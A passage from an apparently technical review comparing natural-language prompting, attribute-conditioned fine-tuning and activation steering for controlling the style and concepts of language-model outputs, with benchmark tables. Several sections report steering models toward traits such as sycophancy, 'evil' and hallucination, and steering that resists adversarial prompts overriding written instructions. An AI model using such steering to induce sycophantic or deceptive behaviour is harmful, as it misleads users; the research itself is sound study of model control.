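Castillo and colleagues compared natural-language instructions with a trained attribute list, using both as baselines for their own model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, which has no official instruction-tuned version, on nearly 900,000 ordinary conversations. Then they asked it to answer ordinary questions while working in an unrelated concept, such as "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". The test used 100 concepts with 10 questions each. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, for answering the question and for fluency.

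To teach the model this skill, Castillo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write conversations in which the replies followed a concept, using 137,001 instructions with three different concepts for each. The concept had to be present from the first sentence, but the reply could not name it or change a correct answer to fit it. A check for changed answers removed about 12% of the replies and left 361,018. Castillo and colleagues then fine-tuned two more versions of the Pythia model on these conversations. They also included plain replies to the same instructions so that the model would still respond normally when nobody requested a concept.

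One version saw each concept as a worded instruction before the question. The other saw a list in the style of SteerLM, with up to four attributes and a level from 0 to 10 for each. The results below also include two stronger models that received only the worded instruction, and Castillo and colleagues' own model, Mancelle-3B:

| Model | Control signal | Concept | Answers the question | Fluency |
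|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Words, no extra training | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Words, trained | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Attribute list, trained | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Words, no extra training | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Words, no extra training | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Mancelle-3B | Separate control channel | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

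The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because both models received the same instructions in the test and differed only in the extra training. With no request, Pythia's replies scored about 0.27, since a reply sometimes touches on a concept by chance. Asking for the concept raised the score by less than 0.2 before the extra training and by more than 1.3 after it, with a small loss of fluency. Prompting alone was therefore no replacement for further training in this weak model.

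The two trained versions started from the same model and used nearly the same conversations, differing mainly in the form of the request. The version with attribute lists scored 0.48 lower than the version with natural-language instructions. Training with lists still gave a large improvement over plain prompting, but about a third less than training with instructions.

The Qwen result is the best evidence here for redundancy. Without any of the special training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored slightly higher than the Pythia model trained on lists. Qwen scored 0.29 without a request, and prompting raised that score by about two-thirds as much as training with words raised Pythia's. A developer who starts with a well-tuned model can therefore get much of the benefit by prompting.

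Prompting gave much of the benefit, but not all of it. The trained Pythia model beat the prompted Qwen model by 0.42, even though Pythia had learned from 300 billion tokens of text and Qwen from more than 10 trillion. Castillo and colleagues didn't train Qwen on the steered conversations, so nobody knows how high it would have scored if they had. The gap may also come partly from how heavily each model used the concept. Pythia learned from its training data to fill each reply with the concept from the first sentence onward. Qwen may have used it more lightly, which would also help explain its much better fluency.

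Mancelle-3B learned during pretraining to receive the concept through a separate encoder, which the conversation cannot alter. Its score of 1.31 required example texts for each concept, and its lead of about 0.11 over the prompted Qwen model is within the margin of error. With only a one-sentence description, which is closer to what a prompted model receives, it scored 1.14. Reliability may be a stronger reason to build control into a model, since both trained versions of Pythia and Mancelle-3B kept more of their steering under adversarial text input than the stronger models did with plain prompting.

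### Why the list may have lost

The list in this experiment had several disadvantages that a list of style scores would not have, so the result does not show that natural-language instructions are a better control signal than scores.

The main one is its vocabulary. The attributes came from Mancelle-3B's control channel, which has 844 of them, made by grouping features found automatically in another model's activations. Few of the test concepts would have had an exact match. Software compared each concept's description with those of all 844 attributes, picked the four closest and set their levels by how close they were. A request for electrical connections might become something like "electronics:9, computer networks:7", whereas a natural-language instruction could name the concept itself. If the list could have included "electrical connections:10", the two requests would have carried much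 the same information.

Some evidence suggests that this translation was poor. Castillo and colleagues compared the matching scores for all 844 attributes with the pattern of attributes in real examples of each concept. The cosine similarity was only 0.03, where 1 means the patterns point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. They also sent the same kind of matches through Mancelle-3B's control channel and got a concept score of 1.10, close to the 1.13 for the list in the prompt. Since two quite different designs scored nearly the same, the choice of attributes may have limited both more than the format did.

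Training also prepared the two versions unequally for the test. The worded instructions came from the same template in both training and testing, but the attribute lists were chosen differently. In training, a list contained only attributes that were noticeably stronger in the reply than in a plain reply to the same question, so it described the text that followed. In the test, there was no reply to check against, and the list contained whichever four attributes matched best.

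An even bigger limitation for this report's question is that the experiment didn't vary the levels, which were fixed by the matching procedure. The judge's three-point scale would also have detected little of the difference between a 6 and an 8. The experiment therefore didn't test the usual argument for scores, which is that they specify degree. Most of the concepts were also topics rather than styles. A topic's name indicates which words and ideas to use, while "fairly formal" gives a model much less to go on, so the advantage of instructions could be smaller for style.

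The judge's concept scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, higher than the 0.52 between two humans rating the same replies. Random errors largely cancel out over 1,000 replies, so they are unlikely to explain a difference of 0.48. But averaging would not remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to overrate replies that state the concept bluntly.

### The same labels as words or numbers

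*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) avoids mismatched vocabularies by writing the same labels in two ways. Its method, ALT, resembles SteerLM's conditioning step but uses short phrases instead of scores. A model generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model or a language model labels each response with a phrase. The model is then fine-tuned on the labeled responses, and the cycle repeats. From the second round, the model generates its new responses conditioned on the most desirable phrase. Training on the labels those responses receive gradually refines how the model responds to the phrase.

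For the comparison with SteerLM, they fine-tuned a Pythia-2.8B chat model to be helpful and harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo placed every response in one of four categories, and only the way of writing the category differed:

| ALT | SteerLM version |
|---|---|
| Harmless and very helpful | harmful:0, helpful:2 |
| Harmless and helpful | harmful:0, helpful:1 |
| Harmless and not helpful | harmful:0, helpful:0 |
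| Harmful | harmful:1, helpful:0 |

With words, the number of "harmless and very helpful" responses rose by 49% over 20 rounds and the number of harmful ones fell by 50%. With numbers, harmful responses also became less common, but neither of the two helpful categories grew. In that case, the model avoided harm largely by declining to answer or writing something irrelevant, and its text drifted much further from the original model's.

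This is better evidence than the Castillo experiment that the wording itself matters, because both versions contained the same information. A likely explanation is that the model had learned roughly what "very helpful" means before this training began. The numeric version also used the word "helpful", but the model had to learn from the data that 2 was the top of the scale and how it differed from 1. If so, more training data should narrow the gap.

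Another of their experiments supports this explanation. In it, ALT and an earlier method, Quark, both sorted responses into five bands by reward. Quark marked each band with a new token that had no meaning at the start, while ALT used phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". Both methods trained GPT-2 large to continue text without toxicity. Abadal Lloret and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. The average was 0.527 for the original model, 0.148 for Quark and 0.082 for ALT. On summaries of Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, ALT's advantage in reward was much smaller, 3.58 to 3.52, but it reached a given reward in fewer rounds.

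The comparison with SteerLM also has limits. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied both the training labels and the final ratings, so the test rewarded agreement with GPT-3.5's view of helpfulness. The SteerLM version used repeated rounds of new responses, whereas the original recipe relies mainly on existing data. There were also only three levels of helpfulness, and the model always aimed for the top one. Three levels are easy to describe in words, but English has no agreed phrases for the ten that SteerLM used. The choice of model may also matter, because this comparison and the one by Castillo and colleagues both used Pythia-2.8B, so the evidence that words work better than scores comes largely from one small model.

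ALT performed worse with free text than with set phrases. In another summarization test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a comment of up to ten words on each summary, such as that it was accurate but lacked detail. After six rounds of training, the model was no better than at the start, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's only 51% of the time. Abadal Lloret and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. Words seem to help when they form a small, consistent set of labels, and scores can be consistent too.

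### Training on varied system messages

The models that gained most from training in these experiments started out weak at following instructions. A developer with a better model would want to know whether training on conditions written in words still adds anything, preferably from tests that use conditions closer to style than to topic.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, tested this with system messages. They suspected that open models handled unusual system messages badly because their training data mostly contained generic ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They had GPT-4 Turbo write three different system messages for each of about 66,000 user requests, combining preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. One message describes a programming mentor whose students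 know the basics and want to see several ways to solve a problem. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a response to fit each message. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the resulting 197,000 examples and called the model Janus.

The test had 921 prompts with new system messages, and GPT-4 Turbo rated each response from 1 to 5 by criteria written for that prompt. Janus scored 4.17, and Mistral 7B Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model, scored 3.93. Human raters judged Janus at least as good as Mistral Instruct in 75% of comparisons.

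That difference mixes two effects, since Janus learned from new responses as well as new system messages. Lee and colleagues separated them by training other versions of the model:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Generally helpful responses, no system messages | 3.88 |
| Responses written for varied preferences, system messages removed | 4.01 |
| The same responses with their system messages | 4.17 |

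The responses account for 0.13 of the total gain of 0.29, and the system messages account for the remaining 0.16, which is the only part that comes from conditioning. That improvement is real but small compared with Pythia's gain in the Castillo experiment, although the scales differ.

Even that may overstate how much control the training added. When Lee and colleagues removed the system messages from the test, Janus's score fell only slightly, so much of the score must reflect general quality. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training responses and did the rating, which could favor a model that had learned to write like it. A better base model was also a good substitute for the training. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a newer model of similar size, scored 4.10 with prompting alone, and Llama 3 70B Instruct beat Janus with 4.39.

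Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, used the same collection of system messages to improve models without changing their weights. They trained a small add-on network on about 65,000 pairs of responses, in which one response fitted the system message better than the other. As the main model writes, the add-on scores the most likely next words for how well they fit the message. The software then picks the word v with the highest total

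ℓ(v) + λ_r · r(v) + λ_c · Δ(v).

Here ℓ(v) is the model's own score for the word v, r(v) is the add-on's score, and the two λ values weight the extra terms. Δ(v) is how much the system message raised the model's score for v compared with a neutral message.

Suppose the message asks for pirate speech, and "Yes" then scores 5 and "Aye" scores 4. With a neutral message the scores would be 6 and −1, so Δ is −1 for "Yes" and 5 for "Aye". The instruction raises "Aye" relative to "Yes", but not enough to change the output under ordinary prompting, which is still "Yes". Setting λ_c to 0.2, even without the add-on, changes the totals to 4.8 and 5.0, and the model writes "Aye".

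Kim and colleagues tested the method on new system messages from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Model | Prompting alone | With SyRuP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.81 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91 | 4.32 |

On IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, SyRuP only matched the strongest alternatives, so the benefit may be greatest for the kinds of preference it was trained on. On those preferences, the smallest model with SyRuP did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter model with prompting alone. The 8-billion-parameter model still gained 0.41 from the extra training, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model.

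## Activation steering compared with prompting

SyRuP strengthens a system message by comparing the model's word scores with and without it. Activation steering makes a similar comparison earlier in the computation, between the activations a model produces on texts with and without an attribute. In direct tests, plain prompting has usually done better. The gap tends to be wide for requests about topics or exact wording, and narrow for broad qualities such as enthusiasm, which are closer to style.

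### Making a steering vector

The simplest recipe, difference-in-means or *DiffMean*, is the subtraction of average activations introduced earlier. Suppose a layer had three activations instead of thousands, with averages of (2, 5, 1) for formal answers and (2, 1, 0) for casual ones. Then the steering vector v is (0, 4, 1), and the update is

h′ = h + αv

A strength α of 0.5 adds 2 to the second activation and 0.5 to the third, and a negative α pushes toward casual writing.

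The vector captures every consistent difference between the two groups, so if the formal answers are also longer, adding v will probably lengthen the output too. The choice of layer also matters. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) traces some failures to layers where the model already represents a concept, but not yet in a form that directly affects which words it produces. For such concepts, DiffMean worked only at later layers.

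DiffMean computes its vector from averages, with no further training. Other methods learn the vector by repeatedly adjusting it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with AxBench, learns one direction w for both detecting a concept and producing it. During training, it adds w to the activations with a strength equal to the average of the k highest values of h · w in the text, where h is the activation at each token and negative values count as zero. It then adjusts w to increase the probability of example responses that contain the concept.

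RePS learns from pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without (y). Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train the vector to increase

Δ = (β / |y⁺|) · log P(y⁺ | x) − (1 / |y|) · log P(y | x),

where both probabilities come from the steered model and |y| is the length of a response. Dividing by length keeps long responses from losing just because they contain more words. The weight β is larger when the unsteered model finds the concept response unlikely, as it would a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A second term does the reverse: it removes the direction from the activations and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response.

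A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions before anyone has named an attribute. It is a wide, shallow network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at once. A language model usually labels the features afterwards, and a developer who wants formality looks for a feature with a matching label.

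### Why strong steering damages fluency

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified model in which steering acts just before the model chooses a word. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, the steered probability of the next word z is

P_α(z) ∝ P(z) · exp(α · M(z)).

P(z) is the ordinary probability of the word z. M(z) is the word's average log-probability after texts with the attribute minus its average after texts without it. If the attribute is formality, a word typical of formal writing has a high M.

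For example, suppose the next word must be "so", "therefore" or "hence", with M values of −1, 1 and 2 for formality. The probabilities change with strength as follows:

| Strength α | "so" | "therefore" | "hence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

At low strengths, steering moves probability from the casual word to both formal ones, "therefore" and "hence". At higher strengths, "therefore" also becomes less likely because "hence" gains faster. As strength increases further, the model nearly always picks the word most typical of the attribute, whether or not it suits the sentence.

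Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probability of most words, like that of "therefore", rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger. Words unrelated to the attribute peak earlier than words that express it, so a useful middle range of strengths changes the style but still leaves the model a choice of words. The peak also shifts with the preceding text, so a strength that works for one prompt can be too high for another. Their proof assumes that each word belongs to exactly one concept, which isn't true of real language, but they found the predicted patterns in tests on eleven language models.

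When Castillo and colleagues doubled the strength of a DiffMean vector on Pythia-2.8B, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, but the combined score for fluency and answering the question fell from 1.01 to 0.25. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports the same trade-off. On AxBench, stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the request, and at earlier layers it eventually lowered the concept score too.

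Some common checks don't detect the damage that steering can do to fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered SmolLM3-3B toward carrots, and it repeatedly produced "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it gets a low perplexity score, which is usually taken as a sign of fluency. Perplexity had a correlation of 0 with a judge's fluency ratings, compared with 0.81 for the share of distinct words in the text.

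### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare activation steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which had responses that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept. For prompting, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction, which they put before the user's request.

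Each method answered ten ordinary requests per concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best one for each concept on five of the requests, and used the other five for the final score. That score is the harmonic mean described earlier, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines the concept score with relevance and fluency. These are averages over the two layers:

| Method | Type | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
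|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Words | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learned vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | Training-free vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting performed best overall, followed by fine-tuning, although prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model. LoReFT trains small changes to the activations, but Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. Prompting scored half again as high on the larger model as on the smaller one, while the steering methods scored the same on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a model that follows instructions better would naturally gain more from prompting than from a steering vector.

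Detecting a concept in a model's activations was much easier than steering the model to express it. A linear probe, which learns a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it, was one of the best detectors, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same direction scored only 0.10 out of 2 when used as a steering vector.

AxBench is less informative about style. Its concepts came from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, which tend to describe particular words and subjects, such as "terms related to apple trees". Prompting may also have had an advantage because the judge and the prompt used the same written description.

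### Broad qualities and exact wording

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that includes requests closer to style. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of specificity. In personality, for example, the model must show autonomy at the broadest level, express it through self-directed choice at the next, and use the word "self-authored" at the narrowest. Each level of each domain has eight concepts, with 70 training and 30 test questions per concept. Every question has one answer that matches the concept and one that doesn't, kept as similar as possible so that a steering vector captures little besides the concept.

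GPT-4.1 mini scored the responses on the same three qualities as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains:

| Method | Broad quality | Manner of expression | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompting with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
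| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |

Xu and colleagues give 2.76 in their text for DiffMean at the broadest level, but their scores for the three domains average 3.00, which also fits their overall figure of 1.98. With either figure, DiffMean came close to prompting on broad qualities and failed almost completely on exact wording. RePS did better on exact wording but still trailed prompting by 1.2 points.

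DiffMean probably fails to include required words because it pushes every token in the same direction, whereas a required word needs to appear once, in a suitable place. A constant push is better suited to a quality such as enthusiasm, which can spread across the whole response.

Steering clearly outperformed prompting on some broad requests. For language features such as redundancy, DiffMean scored 2.98 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 2.72 for prompting. But examples improved prompting's relative performance. Without them, prompting roughly tied with the steering method RePS on broad qualities. With three example pairs, it led by about 0.3 points on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with examples is arguably fairer, since the steering vectors were learned from 70 examples.

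### Resistance in instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning may make prompting stronger but steering weaker. Macocco and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B. They gave each model open requests such as "Tell a story" and tried to make the response include one of 60 concepts. Three steering methods could do this in the base models, but they made the text much less fluent. In the instruction-tuned versions, the text stayed fluent because steering hardly changed it, and the concept scores were barely higher than without steering.

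Macocco and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with SteerEval, where DiffMean did well on three instruction-tuned models. How each team made its vectors may explain part of the difference. For SteerEval, Xu and colleagues used paired answers to questions, much like the text the model would write in the test. Macocco and colleagues used separate sentences about each concept, which resemble a chat response less closely. Their concepts were also mostly concrete things such as carrots, and they leave style control to future work. Their result is a reason for caution about steering chat models, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning blocks steering in general.

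The ranking reversed when the aim was to remove an attribute. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Macocco and colleagues tested only simple prompts, so better ones might close the gap, and toxicity was the only attribute they tried to remove. Still, a user who wants less of an attribute may have more reason to consider steering than one who wants more of it.

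### Personality and knowledge

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared methods on 50 behaviors, from punctuation habits to impersonating Marie Curie. They steered only Llama 3.1 8B, but prompted both that model and GPT-4. They also list fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it. The comparison between prompting and steering on Llama is therefore the only one that holds the model constant. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each response showed the requested trait, from 0 to 100:

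| Behavior | Prompting, Llama 3.1 8B | Steering, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as sycophancy | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's general tendencies but is poor at supplying the facts and vocabulary that a particular character needs. A prompt that names Marie Curie cues what the model has learned about her, while an average difference between activations apparently carries much less of that information.

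Steering's small leads in the first two rows came with a large loss of coherence, which averaged 49.3 across all trials, compared with about 88 for prompting. Relevance to the question also fell sharply. Those averages probably include results at strengths no one would choose in practice, since Bas and Novak tried settings from 1 to 20. But the trait scores don't penalize incoherence, so a lead of two or three points isn't evidence of a better response.

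The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviors would respond to steering. Its correlation with the resulting trait score was −0.05, so a developer has to test each vector. For a vegan persona, more training examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

Results from a newer method suggest a similar split between topics and tendencies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a small set of directions drawn from how activations vary, rather than a single direction. Prompting beat this method on AxBench, where most concepts are topical, but the method beat prompting in all three models on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

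### Better features and closer imitations of prompting

Several researchers have argued that AxBench underestimated steering because the methods it tested were weak. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make this case for sparse autoencoders. They replaced the features' automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each.

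With these features, steering Gemma-2-9B scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, and far above the original result for sparse autoencoders. Prompting also improved, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are easier to understand than the original labels, and it still scored higher than steering. The result applies less directly to users, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that had the clearest labels, whereas a user starts with a quality and may find no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

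In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used prompting as the example for activation steering to imitate. They ran the same response through a model with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other to measure the instruction's effect inside the model. The difference was large for some tokens and close to zero for others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same change at every token.

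Their method, *prompt steering replacement* (PSR), therefore gives each token its own strength:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h · w + b) · v.

The middle factor uses the token's own activations to decide how much steering it gets. Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match the ones the prompt produced. The strongest version does this at every layer. On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, these methods compare as follows:

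| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

PSR beat prompting on both models, though on the smaller one its responses were noticeably less relevant to the request. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), adjusting the steering strength until the responses were as coherent as prompted ones. PSR then scored 83.9 out of 100 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting. On two Llama models it led by only about a point.

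Format instructions were harder for steering, and the best all-layer version followed them less often than prompting did on three of four models. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "use sections" can't specify. Combining steering with prompting worked better than either alone. With a one-layer version, compliance rose by 7 to 24 percentage points over prompting alone, while coherence fell by at most 6.

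PSR still depends on prompting, because it learns from responses obtained that way. It turns a successful prompt into a reusable change to the activations. Its training partly resembles SteerLM's, because Heyman and Vandeputte set α, the steering strength, for each training response to a judge's score for the attribute. In principle this could give values of α a known meaning, but in the personality tests they tuned α for coherence and did not check whether a value of 0.5 produced half as much of a trait.

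A prompt is fixed before the response begins, whereas most steering continues at every token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) made steering more like prompting with *prefix steering*, which adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or there and at the next few tokens. Later tokens can still draw on the altered activations through attention, and the first words of the response also influence what follows. Zhu and Zhu proved that, in a simplified setting, changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention layer's output as adding a token to the prompt.

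In tests on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion, steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and did less harm to accuracy on knowledge and mathematics questions. It could even change the format of a final answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning.

Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the task. Prompting performed well on sentiment and politeness, the two tasks closest to style. Steering gave stronger control in refusing harmful requests and in getting models to write a mathematical answer as plain text. Models tend to put such answers in a box, and instructing them to do so worked well. Steering may be most useful when a request goes against a tendency that prompting alone doesn't overcome.

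### What a vector offers that words do not

Steering strength can take any value, so a user can adjust formality in smaller steps than words like "somewhat" and "fairly" allow. This finer control isn't necessarily more accurate, because the same strength can have different effects on different prompts. Beyond some point, increasing it mostly damages the text.

Steering also keeps style instructions out of the prompt, where they would take up space and a user could cancel them by typing the opposite. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS could keep suppressing a concept under adversarial prompts that overcame a written instruction to avoid it. For requests that a model already follows well, these advantages matter less than the extra work of making a vector for each attribute and finding a suitable layer and strength.

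Steering a model also requires access to its activations, which a service that only accepts and returns text does not provide. Attribute scores don't require this access, so attribute-conditioned training can offer numeric control where steering is impossible, provided the model has learned what the numbers mean.

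## Setting the degree of a subjective quality

Most instruction-tuned models have learned what formality is, but following a request for formality 3 out of 4 also requires knowing how formal a 3 is. Attribute-conditioned training teaches this through labelled responses. Without such training, a developer can explain the levels in the prompt, show examples of them, or measure how the model responds to each request and correct for its errors. Someone must also judge whether a response matches the requested level, which is difficult for a quality like formality or anger.

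### Degree words and bare numbers

In 1959, Norman Cliff found that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can act as multipliers of an adjective's intensity, according to *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*. The level that results therefore depends on the adjective. For example, if "very" multiplies intensity by 1.3, and "polite" and "ceremonious" rate 2 and 3 on a scale of formality, then "very polite" rates 2.6 and "very ceremonious" rates 3.9.

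The effect of an intensity word also depends on the starting point. The ten words that produced only five values came from a test that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of time architects spend on innovation. A second test stated the current share in the prompt. When it was 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced increases about 40 percentage points larger than the weaker ones. At 75%, all ten words produced a new share of 80%. At 89%, "slightly" still led to a small increase, but the model never changed the share when told "considerably". A text that is already formal may leave similarly little room for "much more formal", though the test measured allocations, not prose. It also didn't compare the model with people, who may disagree about these words too.

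*SENSESHIFT* (2026) reports a small experiment with natural-language instructions. GPT-4o mini wrote positive, neutral and negative story endings, with and without "very" in the request, and an automatic sentiment analyzer scored them. Adding "very" made little difference, and few scores reached either extreme. The analyzer may have missed some of the difference, since a sad event told plainly can contain few sad words.

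Chang and colleagues used "slightly" in their rewriting requests for changes below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "much" for changes above 0.5. They grouped the results into matching bins so that vague wording alone would not lower the models' scores. The median miscalibration was still 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version, so even the larger model typically missed by nearly half of the requested change. Chang and colleagues expected some of this error, since the requests did not define how large a change "much" meant.

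A numeric setting such as "formality: 2/7" is less exact than it looks, because it doesn't define how formal a 1 or a 7 is. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Qwen3-8B received such settings from 1 to 7, and GPT-5 mini rated the intensity of the results on the same scale. The rating rose by only 0.32 points per level, or about 1.9 points from the lowest setting to the highest, instead of 6.

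The alternative in that study was a slider that, like SyRuP, compares the model's word probabilities with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", then multiplies the difference by the slider's value. Its ratings rose by 0.61 per level, closer to the ideal of 1. That figure depends partly on how wide a range of multipliers the researchers assigned to the seven levels.

Training on numbers doesn't guarantee a better result. The model Kim and Khalid trained undershot its targets for valence and did even worse on arousal (how excited rather than calm an emotion is), with a slope of only 0.13.

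### The 2024 study of smooth control

*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could produce ten levels of an attribute, numbered 0 to 9. The attributes were anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 300 questions for each. The study measured conciseness by counting words, but the other four attributes had no obvious unit.

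They built a scale from comparisons. GPT-4 read two responses at a time and picked the one with more of the attribute, and the *Elo system*, best known from chess, turned the verdicts into ratings. In this system, a text rated d points above another should win a comparison with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" belonged to a group averaging 860, "I'm quite upset about this" to one averaging 1,572, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" to one averaging 2,134.

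Human annotators then judged pairs of texts whose ratings differed by varying amounts. They picked the higher-rated text about as often as the formula predicts, so the scale reflected human judgments fairly well. Equal gaps on the scale mean that pairs of texts are equally easy to tell apart, which may not be what a user means by equal steps in anger.

For each attribute, Zhou and colleagues fixed a range of ratings and spaced the ten targets evenly across it. If the range ran from 900 to 2,100, for example, level 3 would have a target of 900 + (3/9) × 1,200 = 1,300. They measured calibration as the average distance between the mean rating at each level and its target, and consistency as the standard deviation of ratings among responses to different questions at the same level. GPT-4 Turbo also judged whether each response was relevant to the question.

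They compared prompting with representation engineering (RepE), a form of activation steering. For each model and attribute, they tried a larger set of phrases or steering strengths on separate questions and kept the sequence that worked best. They also tested GPT-4 with the same ten degree words for every attribute, from "extremely not" to "extremely". The table shows calibration errors, which are too small to be Elo points and are probably steps on the ten-level scale:

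| Attribute | Llama 2 13B, chosen phrases | Llama 2 13B, RepE | GPT-4, chosen phrases | GPT-4, fixed degree words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.72 | 1.32 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.32 | 1.68 | 0.45 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 1.24 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 1.30 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 7.17 |

Prompting had lower error than RepE in 12 of 15 comparisons, across three open models and five attributes. But the prompts used phrases chosen by testing. Fixed degree words roughly doubled GPT-4's error on anger and did far worse on conciseness.

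The best phrases also differed between models. To get formality at level 3, GPT-4 needed the phrase "Highly Inappropriate", while Llama 2 70B needed a much milder one. When Zhou and colleagues chose GPT-4's phrases by testing other models, its error on formality rose from 0.73 to 1.29. The settings for Jin and colleagues' learned intervention also varied by model. A sycophancy score of 40 required a flow time of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B but 1.11 in Qwen3-8B. After they trained the Qwen intervention further, the flow time for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. A developer who relies on measured settings has to measure them again after each update.

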